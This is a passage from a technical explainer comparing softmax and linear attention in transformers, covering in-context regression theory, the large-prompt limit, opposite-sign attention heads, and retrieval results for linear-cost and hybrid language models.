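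This layer cannot match the posterior for any choice of $k$ and $v$, because its output is a degree-two polynomial in the tokens, while the Bayes-optimal prediction is not a polynomial when there is a signal and more than one token. The paper calculates the size of the shortfall only for weights that keep the two jobs separate, so that $k$ doesn't overlap with $v$ or $v^*$, and $v$ doesn't overlap with $k^*$. Gradient descent from a random start in high dimensions begins with these overlaps near zero, and they stayed there in simulations. Other local minima exist outside this set, but the ones found in the paper had higher error.

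With these weights, the lowest errors in the shifted-token variant are

$$E_{\text{lin}}=\frac{n(n-1)}{n^2+\nu(n-1)},\qquad E_{\text{soft}}=e^{-c_n\nu+o(\nu)},$$

where the second formula holds for large $\nu$ and $c_n$ is a positive constant. As the signal grows, linear attention's error falls like $n/\nu$, while softmax attention's error falls exponentially. (Corollary 4.3 prints the first rate as $n/((n-1)\nu)$, which agrees with the exact formula only when $n=2$.) For two tokens, the errors are:

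| Shift of the relevant token, in standard deviations ($\sqrt\nu$) | Linear attention | Softmax attention |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.400 | 0.325 |
| 2 | 0.250 | 0.116 |
| 4 | 0.100 | 0.004 |

The gap is largest for long sequences with a perfect signal. In the largest-projection variant with $\nu\to\infty$, softmax attention approaches zero error at every length, as its scores grow without limit. Linear attention's error is $1-(1+m_n^2)/n$, where $m_n$ is the expected maximum of $n$ standard Gaussian numbers.

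| Tokens | Expected largest projection | Linear attention's error |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.341 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.663 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.927 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.989 |

The maximum grows only like $\sqrt{2\ln n}$, so the relevant token's weight rises slowly while the number of irrelevant tokens rises in proportion to $n$. The error therefore approaches 1, which is no better than predicting zero.

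This limit requires a perfect signal. In the shifted-token variant with a fixed shift, softmax attention also fails as the sequence grows, because some irrelevant token will eventually have a larger projection than the relevant one. But softmax attention needs a much smaller shift than linear attention. For long sequences, it works once $\nu$ is clearly above $2\ln n$, while linear attention needs $\nu$ of about $n$ just to halve its error. With 1,000 tokens, these thresholds correspond to shifts of about 3.7 and 32 standard deviations.

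### When the length varies

Linear attention has a further error when sequences vary in length. If $\nu=0$, the best prediction is the plain average of the values, which gives each of the $n$ values a weight of $1/n$. Softmax attention produces these weights at every length by setting all the scores to zero. Linear attention has to use the same weight for all lengths, and the best choice is one over the average length. If lengths of 1, 2 and 3 are equally likely, softmax attention has an error of 0.39 and linear attention 0.50. The linear attention weight is then $1/2$, so it predicts only half the label for a sequence with a single token.

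Varying the sequence length also raises linear attention's error when there is a signal. In the largest-projection variant with $\nu\to\infty$, the error is 0.34 when every sequence has two tokens and 0.39 when the lengths are 1, 2 and 3. Duranthon and colleagues attribute this to poor normalization, which can be fixed by dividing linear attention's output by the actual number of tokens, as many papers on in-context regression already do. This lowers the error for varying lengths from 0.39 to 0.33 and removes the gap at $\nu=0$.

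### Separating the exponential from the denominator

The paper also tests two layers with other nonlinearities. One weights each token by the softplus of its score, $\log(1+e^{s})$, and divides by the sum of the weights. The other uses one plus the error function, an S-shaped curve, with a learned offset and no denominator. Both had errors between those of linear and softmax attention. Varying the sequence length hurt the error-function layer but not the softplus layer, which suggests that the denominator helps attention handle varying lengths. The softplus layer fell further behind softmax as sequences grew longer, because softplus grows only linearly for large scores and so the relevant token's weight cannot outweigh those of many irrelevant tokens. This suggests that softmax's advantage on longer sequences comes from the exponential.

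Since both layers also change the shape of the weights, neither isolates one operation of softmax. The shifted-token variant is simple enough to calculate the missing combinations directly. With exponential weights and no denominator, the lowest error is

$$1-\max_{m}\frac{e^{-m^2}}{1+(n-1)e^{-2m\sqrt\nu}},$$

where $m$ scales the scores. Dividing linear attention's weights by their sum is worse, because the sum can come arbitrarily close to zero and the expected squared error is infinite unless the layer ignores the scores altogether. The table gives the errors for a shift of four standard deviations.

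| Weights | Denominator | 2 tokens | 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| One plus the score | No (linear attention) | 0.100 | 0.855 |
| One plus the score | Yes | 0.500 | 0.990 |
| Exponential of the score | No | 0.162 | 0.542 |
| Exponential of the score | Yes (softmax attention) | 0.004 | Below 0.18 |

The exponential alone reduces the error with 100 tokens but increases it with two. The relevant token's score varies from sequence to sequence, and the exponential magnifies this variation, so the output is sometimes much too large. The denominator lets the relevant token's weight approach one but not exceed it. Most of softmax attention's advantage on this task comes from combining the exponential with the denominator.

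### Learning the directions from limited data

These results assume that training finds the best $k$ and $v$ for the whole distribution of sequences. Duranthon and colleagues also analysed training on a finite dataset, letting the number of training sequences and the dimension $d$ grow in a fixed ratio. They predicted the test error with the replica method, a standard but non-rigorous technique from statistical physics. Softmax attention is no longer optimal in this setting, because it has to estimate the hidden directions from the data. With three tokens per sequence, it still had a lower error than linear attention at every signal strength and dataset size tested, and it approached the best possible error as the dataset grew.

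To check whether training can find these solutions, they trained both layers from random starting weights with L-BFGS, a gradient-based optimiser that also estimates the curvature of the loss. With the penalty on large weights chosen to give the lowest test error, the test errors closely matched the predictions. With a weak signal and a small penalty, training sometimes missed the best solution. In the largest-projection task, starting training from the true directions restored the match with the theory.

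### Is the task built to suit softmax?

The assumption in Proposition 4.2 is close to its conclusion. In the largest-projection variant with finite $\nu$, the relevant position is drawn from a softmax, so it is unsurprising that softmax attention is optimal. The shifted-token variant is better evidence because its exponential follows from Gaussian noise rather than being assumed directly.

The assumption also affects only the exponential. Bayes' rule divides by a sum whatever the likelihoods are, so the optimal weights have a denominator whenever exactly one token is relevant. If some sequences had no relevant token and a label of zero, the optimal denominator would include an extra positive constant, much like the one Evan Miller proposed for softmax.

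The exponential is less robust to changes in the distribution of the projections. If the relevant token's projection had a larger variance than the others but the same mean, a very negative projection would be as informative as a very positive one, and a single softmax head with these scores could not represent the posterior. If the projections instead had a Laplace distribution, which has heavier tails than a Gaussian, the evidence from any one token would be bounded, and the exponential would give extreme tokens too much weight.

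The softplus layer helps answer the objection because it beats linear attention even though it doesn't match the posterior in either variant. A layer therefore doesn't have to fit the task exactly to beat linear attention, although softmax does need that fit to be optimal. All of these comparisons use Gaussian tokens, so they don't show how large the advantage would be on other data.

### Retrieval in language models

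Language models show a similar pattern. Shen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Linear Complexity Language Models*, trained one softmax architecture, LLaMA, and three architectures whose cost grows linearly with the length of the text. The models had from 70 million to 7 billion parameters and trained on up to 300 billion tokens. One test, "needle in a haystack", hid a question and its answer in a long text and then asked the question. The results for the largest models were:

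| Model | Common-sense questions, average score | WikiText-2 perplexity (lower is better) | Needle retrieval score |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA (softmax) | 56.7 | 15.2 | 59.7 |
| TNL | 58.6 | 14.1 | 20.5 |
| HGRN2 | 58.8 | 13.8 | 30.8 |
| cosFormer2 | 57.9 | 13.5 | 23.6 |

The linear-cost models did slightly better than LLaMA on ordinary language tasks but scored at most about half as high on retrieval. Retrieval did not improve steadily with size. TNL scored 28.0 with one billion parameters, higher than with seven billion, so small differences between these scores mean little. The gap did not appear on every long-text task. On SCROLLS, which tests summarisation, question answering and inference on long documents, cosFormer2 scored 15.2 and LLaMA 14.6.

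All three models differ from the linear attention in the theory. TNL fades old information at a fixed rate, and HGRN2 does so at a rate that depends on the input. CosFormer2 has no fading, but it reweights tokens by position and normalizes the output instead of using a denominator. All three also have many layers with other nonlinear parts.

Shen, Li and colleagues attribute the gap to memory. A linear-cost model compresses the text into a fixed-size state, while softmax attention returns to every earlier token at each step. This explanation cannot account for the gap in single-location regression, where $k$ is the same for every sequence. A softmax layer can therefore compute each token's exponential as the token arrives and keep only two running totals, one for the numerator and one for the denominator. In a document, however, the question may come after the text, in which case the model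 cannot identify the relevant token in advance.

When the query varies, the exponential in softmax makes it useful to store every token, and it also prevents a small fixed state from replacing the stored tokens exactly. Suppose a text has 8,192 tokens whose keys are random unit vectors with 128 coordinates, the size of an attention head in these models, and the query equals one of the keys. Linear attention gives the matching token a weight of 1 and the others small random weights with a standard deviation of about 0.09. If the values have variance one, these small weights add up to noise with a standard deviation of about 8, which hides the matching token's value. Softmax attention with the scores multiplied by 20 gives the matching token more than 99.9% of the weight. Storing every token would not help linear attention, because its fixed state already holds everything its output depends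 on.

### Better memories and hybrid models

Newer linear-cost models make better use of a fixed state. Plain linear attention adds $v_tk_t^\top$ to its state matrix $S$ for each new token. The delta rule first checks what the matrix already returns for the key $k_t$ and stores only the difference:

$$S_t=S_{t-1}+\beta_t\,(v_t-S_{t-1}k_t)\,k_t^\top .$$

The delta rule takes one gradient step on the squared error for the newest token. If the same key of length one appears first with the value 1 and then with the value 5, plain linear attention returns 6 and the delta rule with $\beta_t=1$ returns 5. Gated DeltaNet adds a learned factor that shrinks the old state before each update. Kimi Delta Attention, as *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) describes it, uses a separate factor for each coordinate of the key, so some features can decay faster than others. These updates reduce interference,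 but a matrix with $d$ columns still cannot recall arbitrary values exactly for more than $d$ different keys.

*A Systematic Analysis of Hybrid Linear Attention* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compares six linear-cost designs, both alone and in hybrids that keep some softmax layers, using 72 trained models. Recall was measured with RULER, a set of long-text tests that includes retrieval. In models with 1.3 billion parameters, the designs without softmax scored between about 0.1 and 0.35, compared with about 0.42 for a pure softmax model. Most of the hybrids approached or passed the softmax score with one softmax layer for every three linear-cost layers. The hybrids' average score on language tasks hardly changed with the number of softmax layers.

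The gap seems to have narrowed for models without softmax. The best of these reached about half of the softmax score in the 2024 study and about 83% in the 2025 study. This evidence is indirect, because the two studies used different tests, model sizes and text lengths. The 2025 models also trained on sequences of only 4,096 tokens, and retrieval is harder in longer texts. Hybrids had largely closed the gap at this scale, but only because they keep some softmax attention.

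Large models now use the hybrid design widely. *SpectralShift* (2026) lists MiniMax-01, Nemotron-H, Qwen3.5 and Kimi Linear among the models that have adopted linear attention in this form. The number of softmax layers varies:

| Model | Linear-cost layers for each softmax layer |
|---|---|
| Jamba | 7 |
| MiniMax | 6 to 7 |
| Ring-flash-linear-2.0 | 7 |
| Ring-mini-linear-2.0 | 4 |

The figures for the two Ring models come from *Every Attention Matters* (2025), a report by the models' developers, who chose the ratios by comparing training loss at different computing budgets. The report also cites earlier work in which hybrids surpassed pure softmax models in retrieval. Wang, Zhu and colleagues warn that training loss mostly reflects performance on short text, so choosing a ratio this way can leave too few softmax layers for good recall. They recommend one softmax layer for every three to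 six linear-cost layers.

Another kind of hybrid limits softmax attention to recent tokens, which keeps memory use constant. *Kronecker Delta Rule for Long Context Linear Attention* (2026) tested one with a window of 2,048 tokens and five linear-attention layers for every windowed layer. A single windowed layer cannot attend to tokens outside its window, so recall over longer distances must rely on the linear-attention layers or on passing information through several windows.

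In hybrids with full softmax layers, long-range recall depends disproportionately on those layers, according to the studies that *Attention Amnesia in Hybrid LLMs* (2026) reviews. But *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) found that the other layers compute the query that the softmax layers use to find the relevant token. This dependence on the other layers may help explain why RetNet, which fades old information at a fixed rate, had almost no recall in the experiments by Wang, Zhu and colleagues, even with softmax layers added. None of these comparisons separates the effect of the exponential from that of the denominator, because each replaces whole softmax layers.

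## When softmax attention gives the same answer as linear attention

Softmax attention did far better than linear attention when one token held the answer, because large scores could single out that token. But when the scores stay moderate and the prompt holds many examples from one distribution, each example gets a tiny weight, and the output depends only on the distribution. If the inputs are also Gaussian with mean zero and the task is linear, the two kinds of attention give exactly the same answer.

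### The large-prompt limit

Write $a=Mx$ for the transformed query, so that context example $i$ has the score $a\cdot x_i$. Dividing the numerator and denominator of softmax attention by $n$ turns both into averages. If the examples are independent draws from one distribution, both averages settle down as $n$ grows:

$$\frac{\frac1n\sum_i e^{a\cdot x_i}\,y_i}{\frac1n\sum_j e^{a\cdot x_j}}\;\longrightarrow\;\frac{\mathbb E\big[e^{a\cdot z}\,y\big]}{\mathbb E\big[e^{a\cdot z}\big]},$$

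where $z$ is a random context input and $y$ its label. The limit is an ordinary average of the labels under a different input distribution, whose density at $z$ is proportional to the original density times $e^{a\cdot z}$. Statisticians call this reweighting exponential tilting. Label noise with mean zero drops out.

Suppose the inputs are Gaussian with mean zero and covariance $\Sigma$. The logarithm of the reweighted density is then, up to a constant,

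$$a\cdot z-\tfrac12 z^\top\Sigma^{-1}z=-\tfrac12(z-\Sigma a)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(z-\Sigma a)+\tfrac12a^\top\Sigma a .$$

The last term doesn't involve $z$, so it cancels when the density is rescaled to integrate to one. The reweighted inputs are therefore still Gaussian with the same covariance, but their mean moves to $\Sigma a$.

On a linear task, $y=w\cdot z$, softmax attention therefore returns $w\cdot\Sigma a$. Linear attention with $c=1/n$ approaches $\mathbb E[(a\cdot z)(w\cdot z)]=a^\top\Sigma w$, which is the same number. The two agree for every query and every matrix $M$, however large the scores. With $M=\Sigma^{-1}$, both layers return the correct answer, $w\cdot x$.

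Boursier and Boyer (2026), in *Softmax as Linear Attention in the Large-Prompt Regime*, took this identity from earlier work by Valérie Castin and colleagues and used it to transfer training results from linear to softmax attention. They also note that the layer acts on each token as a linear map plus a constant, so Gaussian tokens remain Gaussian. In the limit, the same argument therefore applies to the next attention layer.

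The match is exact only if the inputs have mean zero. If their mean is $m$, softmax attention returns $w\cdot(m+\Sigma a)$, while linear attention returns $w^\top(\Sigma+mm^\top)a$. For one-dimensional inputs with mean 2 and variance 1, and with $w=a=1$, softmax attention returns 3 and linear attention returns 5. The subtractive layer of Han and colleagues avoids this error if it divides its correction term by $n$. It then returns the average label plus the covariance between label and score, which is $w\cdot m+w\cdot\Sigma a$, the same as softmax attention.

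### Inputs that are not Gaussian

Let the inputs be $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and let each label equal its input. Softmax attention approaches

$$\frac{e^{a}-e^{-a}}{e^{a}+e^{-a}}=\tanh(a),$$

and linear attention approaches $a$. At $a=0.1$ the two are close, 0.0997 and 0.1. At $a=1$ they are 0.762 and 1, and at $a=3$ they are 0.995 and 3. An average of labels cannot exceed the largest label, so softmax attention levels off at 1.

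Inputs of fixed length give a less obvious example. Five-dimensional inputs spread uniformly over a sphere of radius $\sqrt5$ have the same mean and covariance as standard Gaussian inputs, so linear attention with $M=I$ still returns $w\cdot x$. Softmax attention with $M=I$ returns only 0.65 times that, because its weighted average of the inputs lies inside the sphere rather than on its surface.

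On a linear task, the softmax limit agrees exactly with linear attention at all score sizes only if $z$ is Gaussian with mean zero. The limit is $w\cdot\nabla\log\mathbb E[e^{a\cdot z}]$, which equals $w\cdot\Sigma a$ for all $w$ and $a$ only if $\log\mathbb E[e^{a\cdot z}]=\tfrac12a^\top\Sigma a$. No other distribution satisfies this equation.

When the scores are small, the shape of the distribution matters much less. Expanding the exponentials to first order gives

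$$\frac{\mathbb E[e^{a\cdot z}y]}{\mathbb E[e^{a\cdot z}]}\approx\mathbb E[y]+\operatorname{Cov}(y,\,a\cdot z)$$

for any inputs with light enough tails. For a linear task with centred inputs, this is again $w\cdot\Sigma a$. A softmax layer can thus come close to linear attention on non-Gaussian inputs by using small scores and multiplying its output by a large constant. In the $\pm1$ example, $10\tanh(0.1)$ is 0.997.

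### Labels that are not linear

With Gaussian inputs and labels $y=f(z)$, softmax attention returns the average of $f(\Sigma a+g)$, where $g$ is Gaussian with mean zero and covariance $\Sigma$. This is a smoothed copy of $f$ evaluated at $\Sigma a$. Linear attention returns only the part of that smoothed function proportional to $a$. The table shows both limits for standard Gaussian inputs in one dimension.

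| Label | Softmax attention | Linear attention |
|---|---|---|
| $z$ | $a$ | $a$ |
| $z^2$ | $1+a^2$ | 0 |
| $z^3$ | $3a+a^3$ | $3a$ |
| $\sin z$ | $0.607\sin a$ | $0.607\,a$ |
| $\cos z$ | $0.607\cos a$ | 0 |

For $f(z)=z^2$ and $a=x$, softmax attention predicts $1+x^2$, which is too high by 1 everywhere. Its mean squared error is 1, compared with 3 for linear attention on the same target.

With scores $\beta x\cdot z$, softmax attention here averages over a region centred at $\beta x$ with variance 1. Raising $\beta$ moves this region outwards, because long inputs get extra weight, but the region never narrows, unlike the window of a kernel smoother. The averaging therefore almost removes fast oscillations at any $\beta$. It multiplies the amplitude of $\cos(3z)$ by 0.011, compared with 0.607 for $\cos(z)$.

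The layer can get around this for some targets. If it multiplies its output by $1/\beta^2$, its prediction for $z^2$ becomes $x^2+1/\beta^2$, and the error shrinks toward zero as $\beta$ grows. At $\beta=3$ the prediction is too high by 0.11. This works because rescaling the input of $z^2$ only multiplies the function by a constant. It also requires a very long prompt.

### The cost of large scores in a finite prompt

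Softmax attention can only average over examples that are in the prompt. With unit covariance, the scores have standard deviation $|a|$ and the reweighted inputs are centred at distance $|a|$ from the origin. At $|a|=3$, a Gaussian input lies at least that far along the direction of $a$ only once in 741 draws, so a prompt with 40 examples will usually contain no such input.

The variance from label noise is $\sigma^2$ divided by the effective number of examples, $(\sum_i e^{s_i})^2/\sum_i e^{2s_i}$, which is the inverse of the sum of squared attention weights. For standard Gaussian inputs, $\mathbb E[e^{a\cdot z}]=e^{|a|^2/2}$ and $\mathbb E[e^{2a\cdot z}]=e^{2|a|^2}$, so for large $n$

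$$n_{\text{eff}}\approx n\,\frac{\big(e^{|a|^2/2}\big)^2}{e^{2|a|^2}}=n\,e^{-|a|^2}.$$

In linear attention, the same label noise has variance $|a|^2\sigma^2/n$, which grows far more slowly.

| Standard deviation of the scores | Softmax: noise variance in units of $\sigma^2/n$ | Linear: noise variance in units of $\sigma^2/n$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 1 |
| 2 | 55 | 4 |
| 3 | 8,100 | 9 |

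The formula assumes a prompt long enough to contain the rare inputs with the largest squared weights, which lie around $2a$. A shorter prompt lacks those inputs, and the main problem is then bias. If each label equals its input and $a=3$, the limit is 3, but softmax attention's output cannot exceed the largest label in the prompt, which averages only 2.16 for 40 standard Gaussian labels.

The limit can therefore be exact but uninformative about a prompt of realistic length. If $M$ is the identity and the query has typical length, $|a|^2$ is about $d$, and the effective number of examples falls by a factor of $e^d$, which is 148 in five dimensions and nearly 500 million in twenty.

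### Convergence and training at finite length

Boursier and Boyer proved how fast the finite-prompt layer approaches its limit. They assume that the context tokens and the query have mean zero and are sub-Gaussian, meaning that their tails are no heavier than a Gaussian's, with scale $\sigma\ge1$ for the context tokens and 1 for the query. Here $\sigma$ measures the spread of the tokens, not label noise. The squared difference between the layer's output and its limit, averaged over prompts and queries, is then at most

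$$c_1\,\sigma^6\,\frac{\ln n}{n^{c_2/\sigma^2}},$$

where $c_1$ and $c_2$ depend on the dimension and the layer's weights. The tokens don't have to be Gaussian, but without that assumption the limit may not be linear.

Because training depends on gradients, Boursier and Boyer proved similar bounds for them. The gradient with respect to the value matrix converges at the same rate, and the bound for the score matrix has $\sigma^{12}\ln(n)^2$ in place of $\sigma^6\ln n$. Both bounds require certain moments to stay finite under the reweighted distribution, which holds for Gaussian and bounded inputs. Boursier and Boyer note that Léa Bohbot and colleagues concurrently found sharper rates for the moments of the output distribution but did not treat gradients.

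The exponent $c_2/\sigma^2$ can be well below 1, so the guaranteed rate may be much slower than the usual $1/n$. For a fixed query, the appendix gives a bound proportional to $1/n$, but with a factor of $e^{4\sigma^2|a|^2}$, which is enormous for the rare long queries that enter the average. The bound is also loose. At $|a|=3$ and $\sigma=1$, its factor is about $4\times10^{15}$, compared with 8,100 in the exact calculation for noise. The theorem proves convergence but does not give a useful estimate of how long the prompt must be.

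Boursier and Boyer then compared training on long prompts with training on infinite prompts. Their transfer theorem covers gradient descent with infinitesimal steps on the expected loss over all tasks. It assumes a smooth loss, the tail and moment conditions above for almost every task, and weights that stay bounded when training uses infinite prompts. For any tolerance $\varepsilon$, there is a prompt length beyond which the softmax layer's final error is at most $\varepsilon$ above that of infinite-prompt training. The proof shows that the two sets of weights stay close for any fixed period of training. Since the finite-prompt layer's error never rises during training, it stays at or below the level reached by the end of that period. The theorem doesn't show that the weights converge at a fixed prompt length, and it gives no rate.

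For linear regression with Gaussian inputs, training softmax attention on infinitely long prompts is the same problem as training linear attention on them. The convergence proof of Zhang, Frei and Bartlett therefore also applies to softmax, with the same special starting point. Boursier and Boyer conclude that a softmax layer trained on long enough noiseless prompts reaches an error as close to zero as desired, for any invertible covariance $\Sigma$. Earlier proofs of this kind for softmax attention assumed that $\Sigma$ was the identity.

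The weights that training reaches in the limit are not the best ones for a finite prompt. When $\Sigma=I$, the score matrix approaches $d^{-1/4}I$ and the value weight approaches $d^{1/4}$. With an infinite prompt, all pairs of these weights with a product of 1 work equally well, and training reaches this pair because of its starting point. For a query of typical length, $|a|^2$ is then $\sqrt d$, which reduces the effective number of examples by a factor of 9 in five dimensions and 22,000 in a hundred dimensions. Training on finite prompts may therefore favor smaller scores.

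Boursier and Boyer trained single-head softmax and linear layers on five-dimensional linear regression with noise variance 0.1. They started from random weights, trained for 500,000 steps and divided the linear layer's output by the actual number of examples. Linear attention had the lower error at every prompt length, but as prompts grew, the gap narrowed, both errors approached the noise level, and the two layers' weights followed more similar paths during training. Results were similar with correlated inputs, but the errors fell more slowly with prompt length and the training curves were more irregular. A practical disadvantage of linear attention was that some of its training runs failed and had to be restarted with a different random seed.

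### Two heads with opposite signs

A single softmax head does worse than linear attention on this task because its output includes the average label, which is pure noise for a linear task with centred inputs. With scores $\gamma\,x_i\cdot x$ for a small $\gamma$, the head returns roughly $\bar y+\gamma\operatorname{Cov}(y_i,\,x_i\cdot x)$, where $\bar y$ is the average label and the covariance is over the examples in the prompt. The covariance contains the information about the answer. To predict on the right scale, the layer has to multiply the whole output by about $1/\gamma$, which also magnifies $\bar y$.

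Large scores concentrate the weight on a few examples, which multiplies the variance by $e^{\gamma^2d}$, while small scores magnify $\bar y$, which multiplies it by $1/\gamma^2$. A single head has to balance these effects, and the product of the two factors is smallest at $\gamma=1/\sqrt d$. *Training Dynamics of Multi-Head Softmax Attention for In-Context Learning* (2024) derived this score size for an optimal single head. It also found that the solution generalizes well to other prompt lengths but poorly to nonlinear tasks.

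A second head removes the compromise. He, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Linear Regression Demystified*, trained softmax layers with different numbers of heads on prompts of 40 examples, with five-dimensional inputs and noise variance 0.1. They started from random weights and did not restrict the matrices. In every head, the score matrix became a multiple of the identity and the value matrix used only the labels. With two heads, the multiples were equal and opposite, and so were the value weights:

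| Trained layer | Score multiple | Value weight |
|---|---|---|
| One head | 0.52 | 1.42 |
| Two heads | 0.13 and −0.13 | 3.50 and −3.50 |

In a four-head layer, one head was positive, two were negative and together played the opposite role, and the fourth shrank to nearly zero. The layer computed the same prediction as the two-head version.

To see why opposite signs help, write $s_i=x_i\cdot x$ and expand a softmax head in powers of its score multiple:

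$$h(\gamma)=\bar y+\gamma\operatorname{Cov}(y,s)+c_2\gamma^2+c_3\gamma^3+\dots$$

The coefficients $c_2,c_3,\dots$ depend on the prompt. Replacing $\gamma$ by $-\gamma$ changes the sign of the odd powers only. Subtracting the two heads therefore removes $\bar y$, the $\gamma^2$ term and every other even term:

$$\frac{\eta}{2\gamma}\big[h(\gamma)-h(-\gamma)\big]=\eta\operatorname{Cov}(y,s)+\eta\,c_3\gamma^2+\dots$$

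As $\gamma$ shrinks, the output reduces to $\frac{\eta}{n}\sum_i y_i\,(x_i-\bar x)\cdot x$, where $\bar x$ is the average context input. This is one gradient step from zero on inputs with their average subtracted. The trained two-head layer has $\eta=2\times0.127\times3.50=0.89$, close to the theoretical optimum of 0.88.

Training balances the heads because the output contains a constant term, $\bar y$ times the sum of the value weights, which adds noise whenever that sum is nonzero. He and colleagues derived an approximate formula for the loss that includes this penalty, and used it to explain why the value weights come to sum to zero and why the score multiples end up equal in size. The formula's optimum is the limit where $\gamma$ approaches zero and the value weights grow infinitely large. At the trained value of 0.13, the relevant noise term is already within 0.1% of its minimum, so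 there is little pressure to shrink the scores further.

The formula's error is guaranteed only to be within order $dH^2n^{-1/5}$ for $H$ heads, which is not small at $d=5$ and $n=40$. The guarantee also assumes value weights of at most order $n^{1/5}$, but these weights grow without bound at the optimum. He and colleagues acknowledge that they have no optimality guarantee for the true loss, though their numerical comparison shows that the formula tracks that loss well when the weights are not too large.

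Their formula suggests that the pair improves on the single head only by a constant factor, although they describe the single head as a nonparametric method and the pair as a parametric one with a better statistical rate. For long prompts, the error above the noise level is about $e\,d(1+\sigma^2)/n$ for the best single head and $d(1+\sigma^2)/n$ for the pair, where $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance. Both errors fall as $1/n$, and the single head's is larger by a factor of $e$, or about 2.7. Cui, Ren and colleagues (2024) also found the same rate for single and multiple heads, with a smaller constant for multiple heads, in *Superiority of Multi-Head Attention in In-Context Linear Regression*. The formula also fits Boursier and Boyer's single-head experiments, in which the gap to linear attention narrowed as prompts got longer.

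He and colleagues also call the trained layer nearly Bayes-optimal up to a proportional factor. At the noise level and ratio of dimensions to examples used in their experiments, their asymptotic theorem allows an error up to 2.1 times the best possible. This factor grows without limit as the noise approaches zero, because least squares fits noiseless data exactly but one gradient step doesn't.

The exponential contributes almost nothing to this solution. He et al. replaced it with $1+Cs$, $(1+Cs)^2$ or $1+\tanh(s)$, for several values of the constant $C$, but still divided by the sum. All these two-head layers learned heads with opposite signs and nearly the same gradient step, with $\eta$ between 0.88 and 1.01. The layers also worked on prompts longer than those in training, which He et al. attribute to the division by the sum.

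After training on prompts of 40 examples, the linear attention layer's error rose on longer prompts, while every softmax layer's error fell. The linear layer's weights had absorbed the factor $1/40$, so with 100 examples its gradient step is 2.5 times too large. Its expected squared error is then about 1.7, worse than always predicting zero. Dividing by the actual number of examples would reduce the error to about 0.17.

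The cancellation also removes the part of softmax attention that nonlinear tasks require. On the three-point example, one head has scores of 1, 0 and −1 and the other has scores of −1, 0 and 1, and both predict 0.755. These predictions cancel, so the layer predicts 0, as linear attention does. Changing the sign of the query swaps the heads, which flips the sign of the layer's prediction. The pair therefore cannot fit any even target, however large or small the scores are.

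### A failure that both layers share

The reduction from softmax to linear attention also extends negative results about linear attention to softmax attention. In *Multi-layer Cross-attention is Provably Optimal for Multi-modal In-context Learning*, Barnfield, Sen and Sur (2026) studied prompts that combine two types of data, such as images and their captions. Each example has a hidden number $u_i$, drawn from a standard Gaussian. The combined input is $x_i=u_i\,m$ plus standard Gaussian noise, and the label is $y_i=\zeta u_i$. The vector $m$ and the number $\zeta$ are fixed within a prompt but change from one prompt to the next.

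The inputs then have covariance $I+mm^\top$, and the best predictor is $w\cdot x$ with

$$w=\frac{\zeta\,m}{1+|m|^2}.$$

A layer with fixed weights would have to divide by $1+|m|^2$, which varies between prompts. If it learns to divide by 2, which is right when $|m|^2=1$, its prediction is twice the correct size when $|m|^2=3$.

Barnfield and colleagues proved that no single attention layer, linear or softmax, can solve this problem exactly with any finite number of heads. They assume that $\zeta$ is independent of $m$ and that neither $\zeta$ nor the length of $m$ takes any particular value with positive probability. Under these assumptions, for any fixed weights, the prediction has zero probability of converging to the best one as the prompt grows.

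Within each prompt, an input and its label are jointly Gaussian, so softmax's reweighting shifts their joint mean by their covariance times the transformed query. This holds even if the attention scores depend on the labels. So each softmax head has the same limit as the corresponding linear head, apart from a constant that an output offset can supply.

The rest of the proof shows that one layer of linear attention cannot match the best predictor on every prompt. In the limit, the part of the layer's coefficient vector proportional to $\zeta$ is $B^\top m$, where $B$ is a fixed $d\times d$ matrix. To match the best predictor, this part would have to equal $m/(1+|m|^2)$, which would make $1/(1+|m|^2)$ an eigenvalue of $B$. But $B$ has at most $d$ eigenvalues, while $|m|$ takes a continuous range of values across prompts. If $|m|$ were the same in every prompt, one layer with the right scale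 would be enough.

The theorem rules out an exact solution but does not give a lower bound on the error. In simulations, the single linear layer's error stopped falling, while models with several layers had errors several orders of magnitude lower on long prompts. These deeper models estimate the inverse covariance from the prompt, with an error that shrinks geometrically with depth. Barnfield and colleagues proved this for linearised attention with one or two trainable numbers, so the proof does not show that trained softmax layers do the same.

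### Which results carry over

Whether a result about linear attention applies to softmax attention depends on the inputs, the labels, the size of the scores and the length of the prompt.

| Result for linear attention | Does it hold for softmax attention? |
|---|---|
| One layer can perform a gradient step for linear regression | Yes, in the large-prompt limit with centred Gaussian inputs. With two opposite heads and small scores, approximately for other centred inputs and shorter prompts too |
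| Training reaches the best linear solution | Yes for one head, with Gaussian inputs, the special starting point and a long enough prompt of unknown length |
| The optimal preconditioner has an exact formula at each prompt length | No, because a single softmax head also has to limit the cost of large scores |
| A layer tuned to one input covariance fails on another | Yes, for Gaussian inputs in the large-prompt limit |
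| The layer learns only the linear part of a nonlinear target | No in general, but yes for two opposite heads as their scores shrink to zero |

The limit also keeps the scores fixed while the prompt grows, so the weight of any one example goes to zero. For one token to outweigh $n$ others combined, when those others have equal scores, its score must exceed theirs by more than $\ln n$, which is 6.9 for a thousand tokens and 13.8 for a million. A model that retrieves single facts from long texts therefore needs a score gap that grows with the length of the text, and the large-prompt theorems do not cover this case.

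## Nonlinear tasks solved by linear attention on learned features

Linear attention can solve nonlinear tasks if an earlier layer transforms its inputs. In a standard transformer, attention layers alternate with feed-forward layers, which are small neural networks that process each token separately. If a feed-forward layer turns every input $x$ into a list of features $\phi(x)$, the next linear attention layer does linear regression on those features, and the model doesn't need softmax's exponential.

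### One added feature

For the three-point example, it is enough to add the square of the first coordinate, so that $\phi(x)=(x_{(1)},\,x_{(2)},\,x_{(1)}^2)$.

| Context input | Features | Label |
|---|---|---|
| $(1,0)$ | $(1,0,1)$ | 1 |
| $(0,1)$ | $(0,1,0)$ | 0 |
| $(-1,0)$ | $(-1,0,1)$ | 1 |

The label now equals the third feature, so the task is linear in $\phi(x)$. The sum $\sum_i y_i\,\phi(x_i)$ is $(0,0,2)$, whereas the same sum over the plain inputs was zero. Linear attention with $c=\tfrac12$ therefore predicts $x_{(1)}^2$, which is correct at every query. At $(0,-1)$, for example, it predicts 0, while one softmax layer predicts 0.845.

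The prediction of such a layer is

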